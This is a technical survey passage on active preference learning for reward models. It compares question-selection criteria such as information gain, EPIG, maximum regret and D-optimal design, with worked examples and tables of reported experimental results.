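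## Choosing comparisons for the use the reward will be put to

Information gain gives equal value to a bit of information about any weight. Ellis and colleagues object that this wastes questions, because some weights affect only a small share of later comparisons but add as much to the entropy as the others do.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has only four moves, and walls block some of the routes. More food is always better, so only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner that tries to learn the whole reward asks about all four foods.

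Some alternatives keep the formula for information gain but change what the information is about. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) sorts a range of selection rules by this target, which may be all of a model's parameters, the location of the best option, or the value of that option. For a reward model, the obvious target is its predictions.

### Information about predictions

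Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). For comparisons it is

EPIG(pair) = E[I(answer on this pair; answer on a test pair)],

where E is an average over test pairs. This is how much the learner should expect its uncertainty about the rater's answer on a random test pair to fall. Maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing the expected log loss, which charges the learner −log p when it gave probability p to the answer that the rater then gives. EPIG needs a test distribution, as misclassification error does, but it doesn't stall in the way that the knowledge gradient can.

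EPIG takes more computation than information gain. With K sampled weight vectors and M sampled test pairs, scoring one candidate takes about M × K steps, compared with K for information gain.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that measurements can provide a lot of information about a model but almost none about the predictions it has to make. In their example, the learner measures an unknown function whose values at distant points are almost unrelated, but has to predict it only between 0 and 1. Measurements at widely spaced points far from that interval each add about half a bit, so the total information gain grows without limit, while the information about the predictions shrinks to zero. This is much less of a problem for a linear reward with a few weights because, as they note, less uncertainty about the parameters of a linear model typically means less uncertainty about its predictions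 in general.

Their experiments used more flexible models, and the learner asked for labels on single items instead of comparisons.

| Task | Labels | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, pool of 100,000 points | 50 | 100 | EPIG far ahead of information gain, which did worse than random choice |
| Three standard datasets, two types of model | 300 | 20 | EPIG better than information gain or equal to it |
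| Handwritten digits, three versions | 300 | 20 | EPIG better than information gain and random choice in all three |

On the artificial data, information gain got worse as the pool grew. A larger pool contains more outliers, and information gain picked them because the model was most uncertain about them. With the digits, EPIG's lead was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool held all ten digits in equal numbers, so 80% of it was irrelevant. EPIG still performed well when the test distribution was unavailable to the learner, which drew its test items from the pool instead.

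### Agreement between two possible rewards

Ellis and colleagues offer a more general method. The developer supplies a metric f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions, with weights w and w′, agree for the intended use. Ideally, the learner would choose the comparisons that make the learned reward agree best with the true one. Four steps turn this aim into a score the learner can calculate.

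1. The true weights are unknown, so the learner puts a second draw from its belief in their place. The aim becomes a high average of f(w, w′), where w and w′ are independent draws from the final belief.
2. Planning the whole series of questions is intractable, so the learner looks one answer ahead. A pair's score is Σ p(y) · E[f(w, w′) | y], where the sum covers the possible answers y, and both draws come from the belief updated on y.
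3. Sampling from every possible updated belief would be slow. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of w is its present probability multiplied by p(y | w) / p(y). Both draws need this correction, so E[f(w, w′) | y] = E[p(y | w) p(y | w′) f(w, w′)] / p(y)², and the average on the right is over the present belief.
4. One factor of p(y) cancels against the weight in step 2.

The result is

score = Σ E[p(y | w) p(y | w′) f(w, w′)] / p(y), with p(y) = E[p(y | w)].

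The learner can therefore draw one sample of weight vectors before each question and use it for every candidate pair and every answer.

Information gain is a special case, if f may depend on the answers so far. Set f equal to log p(w | y), the log of the updated probability of w. The second draw then appears only in p(y | w′), which averages to p(y) and cancels the denominator. What remains is

Σ E[p(y | w) log p(w | y)],

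which is minus the expected entropy after the answer. The present entropy is the same for every candidate, so the pair with the highest score is the pair with the largest information gain. This stretches the idea of a metric, since w′ has no effect on f.

A closer analogue compares two rewards by setting f to 1 if their weight vectors are identical and to 0 otherwise. For a finite list of candidates, the expected agreement is then Σp². Two different vectors count as a complete disagreement even if they rank every test pair the same way, which is the simplest form of the objection to entropy.

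Now let f be the share of test pairs that the two rewards rank the same way. If the belief puts probability q on the first option being truly preferred, two draws agree on that pair with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

Maximizing agreement therefore minimizes the average of q(1 − q), the curved substitute for misclassification error that avoids stalls. In the earlier example, the knowledge gradient selects a rare pair first. Maximizing agreement selects the common pair instead, because comparing it raises agreement by 0.045, while comparing the rare pair raises it by 0.005.

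The next table applies these scores to the three written answers, with constant-error noise of 15% and all three tests equally likely.

| Comparison asked | Information gain (bits) | EPIG (bits) | Expected agreement on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A with B | 0.390 | 0.060 | 0.58 |
| C with B | 0.390 | 0.121 | 0.66 |
| A with C | 0.390 | 0.121 | 0.66 |

Ellis and colleagues point out that their greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement if expected agreement is adaptive submodular. Like information gain, agreement on test pairs fails this condition because an answer that contradicts an earlier one can make the next question more valuable.

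### Three tests with a change of domain

Ellis and colleagues tested policies built from three metrics. The log-likelihood metric measures how probable it is that a rater with one reward would choose the option that the other reward scores higher in each test pair. The ρ-projection turns each reward into a list of choice probabilities over a set of options, then measures the distance between the lists. EPIC distance is designed to ignore differences between rewards that can't change the best policy, and it needs step-by-step data about a robot's movements.

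The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model and chose the truly better option about 95% of the time. In each experiment, the researchers collected comparisons in one domain and evaluated the learned reward in another.

| Experiment | Questions about | Reward used on | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, 15 features | Options with normally distributed features | Options with 10 of the features close to −1 or +1 | 50 |
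| Robot that feeds a patient | One make of robot arm (Sawyer) | Another make (Jaco) | 100 |
| Reddit comments | r/askvet | r/askphilosophy | 50 |

The new policies outperformed information gain in all three experiments, with a reported improvement of up to 85%. The robot's reward was nonlinear in the unknown parameters, the coordinates of where the patient wanted the spoon. The Reddit reward was a weighted sum of 11 text measures, such as sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post. The Reddit raters were simulated with 50 randomly drawn weight vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how real readers of the two forums differ.

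The results are weaker evidence about ordinary reward learning because the new policies had a description of the target domain and information gain did not. No experiment kept the domain fixed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if questions and tests came from the same domain. In the linear experiment, the ten altered features kept a mean of zero and a variance of about one, so the typical reward gap did not change. The advantage there may come partly from the metrics as well as from the change of domain.

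Matching the policy to the metric didn't always work either. On the Reddit comments, the ρ-projection policy was ahead on the ρ-projection metric after fewer questions, but the log-likelihood policy eventually overtook it. Ellis and colleagues suspect that greedy selection caused this.

### Errors that an optimizer finds

If the reward will be used to train a policy (a rule for choosing what to do or write), predicting the test pairs can be the wrong goal, even if the predictions are perfect. Training searches for the options with the highest learned reward, and random pairs seldom include them.

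Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers to a question, and exactly one cites an invented source. The learned reward has every weight right except the one on invented sources, which is large and has the wrong sign, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. The misclassification error is only 0.2%, because just 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs include that answer, but a policy that picks the answer with the highest reward will pick it every time.

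A learner that scores questions by random test pairs gives a low score to questions that would reveal this mistake. If it is undecided about the sign of that weight, one question lowers the misclassification error by only 0.0007. The same question has the full information gain of 0.39 bits because entropy pursuit ignores how often a feature matters, which is an advantage here.

Conversely, a reward may rank many pairs wrongly and still produce the best policy, if the mistakes concern options the policy would never choose. In a simulation where a swimming robot had to stop at a goal, Lindner and colleagues obtained much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

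### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by the damage that a wrong reward could do. They describe paths by costs instead of rewards. If the true weights are w but the robot plans its path for w′, the regret is

r = (cost of the chosen path under w) / (lowest possible cost under w).

For each pair of weight vectors, the learner adds the regret from following the first vector's best path when the second is correct to the regret from the reverse mistake. It multiplies this sum by the probabilities of the two vectors, so the score favors pairs that are plausible and would cause high regret if confused. The learner then shows the rater the best path for each vector in the highest-scoring pair. The score does not average over the rater's possible answers.

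Ellis and colleagues restate the regret as a difference in reward. For a linear reward, the sum of the two directions then simplifies to

(w − w′) · (x − x′),

where x is the best option under w and x′ the best under w′. It is zero whenever both vectors lead to the same choice. In the running example, raters with weights (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) both like answer C best, so telling them apart is worth nothing. The largest value is 5, for comparing C with B or A with C, while comparing A with B scores 2.

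Wilde and colleagues compared the method with information gain, using simulated users who made more mistakes on close pairs. Each task had ten questions and 200 repetitions.

- In a driving task with four features, the two methods did about equally well. Maximum regret produced better paths from the second to the eighth question and information gain was slightly ahead at the end. Information gain also estimated the weights more accurately.
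- In a version with more features, the median path chosen after information gain still cost about 5% more than the best one after ten questions. With maximum regret, the mean and median excess were close to zero by the eighth.
- In a navigation task with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. After eight, the average excess cost with information gain was still about 15%, although the median was zero. The errors in the weights were equally large for both methods.

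Maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer in the driving task. Users answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% of the others, because paths with high regret differ a lot in cost. The learner benefited from the more accurate answers even though it wrongly assumed that users erred equally often on every pair.

The method requires finding the best option for any weight vector. A robot with a good path planner can do this given enough computing time. It is much harder for written answers, because approximating the best answer under a given reward may take a whole training run.

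### Information about which policy is best

Lindner and colleagues considered asking whichever question gives the most information about the identity of the best policy. They rejected this because the learner would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, and because it could waste questions on separating policies that are equally good. Their method targets differences in return, the total reward that a policy expects to collect:

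1. Draw several reward functions from the belief and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question with the largest information gain about that difference.
4. Update the belief with the answer, retrain the candidates from time to time, and repeat.

In the robot's search for food, the cherry adds the same amount to the return of both routes, so it doesn't affect the difference between them and the robot never asks about it.

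The next table gives the regret of the final policy after 20 questions in two simulated tasks, in which a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The simulated expert rated short clips instead of comparing them.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Policy-directed, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
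| Policy-directed, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| Policy-directed, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain did no better than random questions because it spread its questions along the whole corridor. The policy-directed method first asked about clips near the starting position, then moved on as the policy learned to travel further. When its candidate policies were trained only at the start of training and so became out of date (lower rows), its regret roughly tripled for one robot and rose more than fivefold for the other, but stayed below that of information gain.

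However, the difference from information gain was small in the same driving simulator that Wilde and colleagues used. A run with frequent updates also took about 40 hours to compute, compared with two or three hours for the simpler methods.

### Demonstrations and treatment choices

Two later studies help to show when the intended use matters. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that infers the reward from demonstrations. It chooses the situation in which a person will next show it what to do. One of their criteria, Reward-EIG, is the information gain about the reward. The other, PAC-EIG, is the information gain about whether the learned policy's action in each situation is the best one, almost the best, or worse by more than a set tolerance. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

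The experiments compared Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG on small grids with random rewards, using 16 runs for each setting. When every square was equally likely to be the starting point, the two criteria did about equally well at learning the reward and at producing a good policy. When there were only two starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that weighted each square by how often the policy visited it did much better than Reward-EIG, and reached zero regret by the fiftieth question. Without these weights, PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG. Switching the target from rewards to decisions therefore achieved little without information about which part of the grid the policy would use.

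PAC-EIG has a theoretical advantage in that Bajgar and colleagues prove a limit on the expected number of demonstrations it needs, even though their demonstrator makes more mistakes when two actions are close in value. Until the policy is reliable enough, some situation always offers at least a minimum amount of information, and the total to learn is finite. The tolerance makes this possible, because a learner that accepts any nearly optimal action doesn't have to work out which of two close actions is better.

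The other study comes from medicine and uses pairwise comparisons. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, ask how to choose between two types of drug for Parkinson's disease when each helps some symptoms and worsens others. Clinicians compare pairs of outcomes, each described by 13 symptom scores. The aim is to estimate, for each kind of patient, the probability that the outcome under one drug would be preferred to the outcome under the other. They choose comparisons by the information gain about this probability.

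They compared it with information gain about the whole preference function, with EPIG and with random questions. All four used the same statistical model and the same candidate pairs, and EPIG had the right test pairs. The simulated clinician's preferences were linear in the symptoms, with weights that depended on the patient's age and sex. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated probability after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 15 runs.

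| Method | Drugs almost equivalent | Mild difference | Strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| Information gain | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| EPIG | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Targeted criterion | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

This is the cleanest comparison of the criteria because only the target differed. Criteria ranked higher the more closely their targets matched the final question, except when the drugs had almost the same effects and the three informed criteria tied. The criterion with the closest match also led to better treatment decisions. When the drugs' effects differed mildly, its regret from choosing the wrong drug was about a third of EPIG's and a quarter of information gain's.

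The gap narrowed with more comparisons. After 150 comparisons with a mild difference, the errors were 1.7 for information gain, 0.4 for EPIG and 0.3 for the targeted criterion. The choice of target matters most when the number of comparisons is small relative to how much there is to learn.

### The case for ignoring later use

All these methods need a forecast of how someone will use the reward, and if the forecast is wrong, they ask the wrong questions. Suppose a learner can ask six questions, each with a 15% chance of a wrong answer, about two unrelated weights, one on accuracy and one on brevity. It starts out knowing nothing about the sign of either weight. It can split the questions evenly, which is roughly what entropy pursuit does, or ask only about accuracy because it expects every test to concern accuracy.

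| Questions | Error if all tests concern accuracy | Error if all tests concern brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Three on each | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Six on accuracy | 0.027 | 0.500 |

Compared with an even split, a correct forecast improves the result by 0.034, and a completely wrong one worsens it by 0.439. The even split is therefore better if just over 7% of the tests turn out to concern brevity.

Forecasts of how a reward will be used are often wrong because people reuse rewards and the data behind them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalizes, since it is designed to find a good policy in a single environment. Giordani and colleagues warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare in the target population. A developer who later wants to treat those groups, or to train a different policy, would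 have to collect new comparisons. Comparisons chosen for information gain are more likely to cover the new use.

How much this matters depends on the features. Wilde and colleagues found that weights that gave a good path in one driving scene usually gave good paths in five others, with a correlation of 0.92 between the excess costs. The error in the weights was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.28. Driving scenes share features such as speed and distance to other cars, so a question chosen for one scene is useful in the rest. In the navigation task, most features recorded whether the robot crossed a particular area, and a good path for one journey did not predict a good path for another.

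Using information gain also involves a judgment about what matters, though the developer may not notice making it. Information gain spreads questions over the model's uncertainty, which the developer determines by choosing the features and the initial belief. If three independent features describe politeness and one describes accuracy, politeness will get about three times as many questions.

A broad forecast is a reasonable compromise. The developer can draw test pairs from several possible uses, including unlikely ones, and score questions by EPIG or expected agreement. In the example with six questions, the learner would not ignore brevity if the forecast gave it even a fifth of the tests. If a policy will train against the reward, the developer should also include the policy's recent outputs in the test pairs and replace them as the policy changes.

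## Reward models with many parameters

The calculations so far need a belief over a handful of weights. A reward model for text may have billions of parameters, and no learner can keep an exact belief about that many. Even a normal distribution over 7 billion parameters would need a covariance matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Some researchers therefore keep a belief about only the network's last layer, which is a linear reward. Others draw a small sample of whole networks that fit the answers so far. Experiments with both approaches mostly compare uncertainty scores with random selection. At best, the scores cut the number of comparisons needed to a third, and in some experiments they gave no advantage.

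### The last layer as a linear reward

Developers often build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that returns a weighted sum of the network's internal features. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 of these features and GPT-3 has 12,288, according to Liu and colleagues. If the features stay fixed, fitting the new layer to comparisons is the linear problem described in the earlier sections.

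Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this to choose comparisons. Let v be the feature difference between two options, and p the model's current estimate of the chance that the rater picks the first. The information matrix adds up a contribution from every comparison asked:

M = Σ p(1 − p) v vᵀ,

where v vᵀ is the table of products of every two entries of v. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer, which is ¼ for a toss-up and near zero for a foregone conclusion. A comparison therefore contributes most when the options differ a lot in their features and the outcome is still in doubt. With 4,096 features, M has about 17 million entries, which is manageable.

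After enough comparisons, the belief is close to a normal distribution with covariance matrix M⁻¹. Early on, M has no inverse, because n comparisons can inform the learner about at most n directions. The usual remedy is to add the inverse covariance matrix of the initial belief to M. The entropy of the belief is then

H = constant − ½ log₂ det M,

where det is the determinant. Lowering the entropy means raising the determinant of M, and this is D-optimal design. For one more comparison, the information gain is

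½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)s²), with s² = vᵀM⁻¹v,

where s² is the variance of the predicted reward gap between the two options.

V-optimal design targets predictions instead. It minimizes the average of s² over the test pairs. (Kessels averaged the variance of predicted choice probabilities, which is a close relative.)

### An example with two weights

Suppose the learner's beliefs about two independent weights have variances of 4 and 1. The first weight determines the preferred option in 5% of the test pairs and the second in the other 95%. The two options in each pair differ by one unit in the relevant feature. Each answer works like a measurement of one weight with a noise variance of 1, which reduces that weight's variance from σ² to σ²/(σ² + 1).

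| Question about | Variance of that weight | Information gain (bits) | Average prediction variance | Fall in that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 0 | 1.150 | |
| First weight | 4 → 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.990 | 0.160 |
| Second weight | 1 → 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.475 |

The question about the first weight provides more than twice as much information, but the question about the second lowers the average prediction variance three times as much.

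For the second question, each criterion selects the weight it did not select first, although the two scores are close under V-optimality (0.160 to 0.158). Both learners have then asked about each weight once and hold the same belief. After that they diverge again, and in the long run the entropy criterion divides the questions equally, while V-optimality gives the second weight about 81% of them.

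The figure of 1.16 bits also shows a weakness in the normal approximation, since an answer with two possible values can't carry more than one bit. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a pair that differs by 2 in one feature matches this noise level when both outcomes are equally likely. If both beliefs have a mean of zero, the exact gains for such pairs are 0.58 and 0.33 bits. The approximation ranks the pairs in the same order, but it is inaccurate while the belief is wide.

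### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

D-optimal design does offer a guarantee about predictions, though for the worst case and not the average. Suppose the learner has a fixed list of pairs and gives pair i a share πᵢ of its questions. With equal noise on every pair, the information per question is M(π) = Σ πᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the following statements are equivalent:

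- the shares maximize det M(π), so the design is D-optimal;
- the shares minimize the largest value of vᵢᵀM(π)⁻¹vᵢ on the list, so the design has the smallest possible worst-case prediction variance (G-optimality);
- that largest value equals d, the number of features.

With n questions and a noise variance of 1, the worst prediction variance is then d/n.

The proof uses two facts. First, the average of vᵢᵀM(π)⁻¹vᵢ, weighted by the shares, is d for any choice of shares, so the largest value is at least d. Second, vᵢᵀM(π)⁻¹vᵢ is the rate at which log det M(π) grows as pair i receives more weight. If some pair had a value above d in a D-optimal design, moving questions to that pair would increase the determinant, which the design already maximizes.

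The theorem requires the feature differences to span all d dimensions, and it takes the worst case over the same pairs that the learner can ask about. It ignores the initial belief and lets each pair's share of the questions be any fraction. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend it from pairs to ranked lists and show that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 lists. That limit is 55 for ten features but about 8.4 million for 4,096, so rounding the shares to whole questions could matter a great deal when there are many features.

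Adaptive comparisons violate two further conditions. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the information in an answer depends on the reward gap, so the best share of comparisons to give each pair depends on the unknown weights the learner is trying to estimate. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by replacing p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring one option over the other, with a constant lower bound and fixing the whole design before anyone answers. The substitution weakens their guarantee by a constant factor. They also tried a more adaptive design and found no benefit for pairs.

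The other condition is statistical. Standard error bounds for the estimated weights assume that earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. The main algorithm in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* chooses questions in adaptive rounds, so it has to ask them all again and fit the final model only to the new answers. A learner with an exact Bayesian belief would not need to repeat the questions, because Bayes' rule gives the same result however they were chosen. But a learner with a large network can only approximate that belief.

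### Why random selection is a strong competitor

The theorem helps explain why active selection may achieve little. Suppose there are 100 independent features and every pair differs by one unit in a single feature. Ten common features account for 90% of the test pairs, and 90 rare ones account for the other 10%. The table gives the prediction variance after n questions, assuming a noise variance of 1 and an n large enough that the initial belief does not matter.

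| How the learner chooses | Share of questions about common features | Average variance | Worst variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the test distribution | 90% | 100/n | 900/n |
| D-optimal | 10% | 100/n | 100/n |
| V-optimal | 50% | 36/n | 180/n |

Random selection and D-optimal design have the same average variance. Random selection distributes questions across features in proportion to how often the tests use each one, while D-optimal design distributes them equally, and the effects of this difference cancel exactly in the average. V-optimal design reaches the same average variance with 36% as many questions.

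Random questions drawn from the test distribution give an average variance of d/n for any linear reward with equal noise. D-optimal design keeps even the worst variance at d/n, so its average can't be higher, but it may not be any lower. Its average is lower when some pairs are more informative than others, because it can favour pairs with large feature differences. Its clearest advantage is on rare features, which random questions seldom involve.

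### Results on language-model data

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their D-optimal method on two collections of prompts and answers. They took 2,000 prompts with two answers each from Anthropic's preference data, and described each answer by 36 features. They also took 2,000 questions with five answers each from the Nectar dataset, and described each answer by 100 features. They fitted a linear reward to the real preferences, then used it to simulate raters. They measured error as the number of wrongly ordered pairs per question, averaged over 100 runs.

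On the Anthropic data, the D-optimal method needed 300 questions to reach the error that random selection and two other methods reached with 1,000. On Nectar, it needed 150 questions to match the next-best method at 500. These reductions are large, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated preferences were exactly linear and the reward had far fewer features than a language model computes.

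Shen and colleagues tested a setup closer to practice. Their reward model was a small network with three hidden layers, applied to the representations from one of three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A larger reward model judged the answers in place of human raters. The data were Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" sets, with 40,000 training prompts and 10 answers to each. In every round, the learner selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000 candidates, then retrained the whole network.

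Choosing the best batch exactly is intractable. One shortcut is to rank each pair by how fast the determinant would change if that pair's weight in the full pool changed. For D-optimality, this rate is proportional to p(1 − p)s², calculated as if the learner had already asked about the whole pool. The shortcut scores each pair separately, so the learner can still choose several near-duplicates in the same batch.

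Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods, including random choice, on 2,000 test prompts with 500 answers each. They measured 1 minus the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards within each prompt, and the true reward of the answer that the learned model ranked first. Two versions of D-optimal selection did best on both measures and varied least between runs. Smaller batches, with more frequent retraining, improved them further. The paper plots the margins over random selection instead of tabulating them, so it is hard to tell how many labels D-optimal selection would save.

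One of the losing methods, BatchBALD, also selects pairs to reduce the entropy of the belief, but it uses a belief about the whole network. Its goal is nearly the same as the winning method's, so the winner probably did better because it approximated the belief better. Another losing method selected pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%. This is the mistake described earlier of choosing pairs with uncertain outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are informative. This method improved most when the learner could also compare answers to different prompts.

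A last-layer method depends on the features already being good. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the features also changed each time the network was retrained, so a matrix calculated before retraining describes weights on features the network no longer uses. To account for past comparisons, the learner has to recalculate the matrix from all of them.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that last-layer uncertainty identifies pairs a model gets wrong. They trained a model that reads two answers together and predicts the gap between them, and calculated its uncertainty from a matrix of the same form as M. On two benchmarks, accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge also gave more accurate preferences than sending the same number of random pairs. Choosing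 training data is a harder test because a training label has to improve predictions on other pairs, while the judge only has to correct the pair it is given.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that active selection brought little or no benefit over random sampling in experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The comparisons were between answers that the model generated during training. The paper attributes the result to the variety of answers already in the pool and to how much modern language models have learned before DPO.

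The result is a reason for caution about small gains, but it doesn't settle the question for reward models. The study tested only one strategy, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. That strategy selected prompts by entropy, then filtered pairs by the difference in their predicted rewards. Neither step calculates the information gain about a reward model's weights or estimates later mistakes.

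### Sampling whole networks

The other approach uses an ensemble or dropout and doesn't need fixed features. An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Dropout uses one network but switches off a random selection of its units for each prediction. In both cases, the learner treats the resulting networks as a sample from its belief and can put their predictions into the sampled formula for information gain.

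A common alternative is to score each comparison by how much the networks disagree. If a share q of the networks predicts that the first option is better, the score is q(1 − q), which is highest when the networks split evenly. Like volume removal, this score does not account for how reliably the rater can answer.

Xu and colleagues point out that the networks in an ensemble of ordinary reward models can disagree about the reward of a single answer while agreeing on every comparison for that prompt, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison. A learner should instead measure how much the networks disagree about pairs of answers.

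Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested both scores with both kinds of sample in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The learner learned a reward from comparisons between clips of simulated robots and traffic, then used it to train a policy from recorded data. They first found that on many standard tasks, a reward of zero everywhere worked about as well as the true reward. The table covers five tasks where the zero reward did worse. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

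| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

With an ensemble, disagreement beat random questions on four of the five tasks and information gain on three. With dropout, information gain lost to random questions on all five. The averages come from only three runs, so the order of the two ensemble methods is uncertain, but the poor results for dropout are consistent. Active selection can do worse than random questions when the samples represent the belief poorly.

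### Filtering in a smaller space

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes a better way to draw the sample. Its method, PreferenceEKF, is based on evidence that a network can learn many tasks by changing its parameters along far fewer directions than it has parameters.

1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons, saving copies of its parameters along the way.
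2. Use the differences between these copies to find 200 directions in parameter space.
3. Start with a normal belief about how far to move in each direction.
4. Draw 100 sets of movements from this belief and convert each into a full network.
5. Calculate the information gain of the available pairs from the predictions of these networks, and ask about the best pair.
6. Update the belief with an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate. Return to step 4.

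The filter needs only the latest answer, whereas the competing methods retrain on all past answers. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. However, the learner can't represent uncertainty outside its 200 directions, so it can't choose questions to resolve that uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a robotic hand. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learner asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and the simulated rater was wrong on roughly 5–15% of them. They measured performance by the log-likelihood of the answers to 3,000 test questions. The next table shows how much better information gain did than random questions, measured by the normalized area under the log-likelihood curve over 12 runs.

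| How the learner samples networks | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained network. Active questions helped the ensemble most. PreferenceEKF had the best overall results, but active questions helped it so little that the difference may be due to chance. With active questions throughout, PreferenceEKF was ahead of the ensemble by 0.05 and of dropout by 0.25. How the learner represented its belief mattered more in these results than how it chose questions.

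Zhou and Biyik also compared three scores and ranked information gain first, disagreement second and predictive entropy third. Predictive entropy is H(answer) without the correction for the rater's noise. Information gain was the only score with which active questions did at least roughly as well as random ones for every sampling method. With the other two scores, active questions did not beat random ones for the two strongest methods. These results fit the earlier evidence that a score should account for how difficult a question is for the rater, and suggest that the advantage Shin and colleagues found for disagreement may not generalize.

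The benefit disappeared when Zhou and Biyik used preference labels from a crowd of people. Active questions did no better than random ones for any of the five methods, and no method predicted the answers well. They suspect that the people had different preferences, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. Better predictions also didn't lead to better policies in the simulated tasks, where the rewards learned by all five methods produced policies of similar quality.

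### Precision or sign

No published study appears to compare information gain with expected misclassification error for neural reward models. Mukherjee and colleagues leave average prediction error to future work. Shen and colleagues chose D-optimality partly because a criterion based on predictions would have required them to specify test pairs. The other scores tested on neural networks measure uncertainty about an answer, not the mistakes that the answer would prevent. EPIG beat information gain with flexible models, but the learner in those tests asked for labels on single items, not comparisons between pairs.

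*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* comes closest. It objects that D-optimal and G-optimal designs consider only how uncertain the learner is about a reward gap, and not whether the gap could be zero. A wide range of plausible gaps that lies entirely above zero leaves no doubt about which option is better, while a narrow range that includes zero does. The paper's greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

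(margin of error of the gap) − |estimated gap|.

This takes one evaluation per pair and needs no separate test distribution. Unlike the knowledge gradient, it doesn't estimate how an answer would change predictions on other pairs. The paper reports that its methods learned more than existing methods from the same number of labels, on both real preference data and synthetic data.

Its theoretical example has d unrelated pairs, all with a reward gap of 1 except for one near-tie with a gap of ε. The learner must get every pair right with high probability. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on uncertainty needs about d/ε² questions, because it spreads them over all the pairs until it has resolved the near-tie. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a near-tie gap of 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 questions for the uncertainty rule and 200 for the greedy rule.

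The size of this saving depends on requiring the learner to get every pair right. If the 100 pairs are equally likely to be tested and the learner has settled all but the near-tie, its misclassification error is at most 0.5%. Nearly all of the extra 9,800 questions go towards removing that error, on a pair whose two options are almost equally good.
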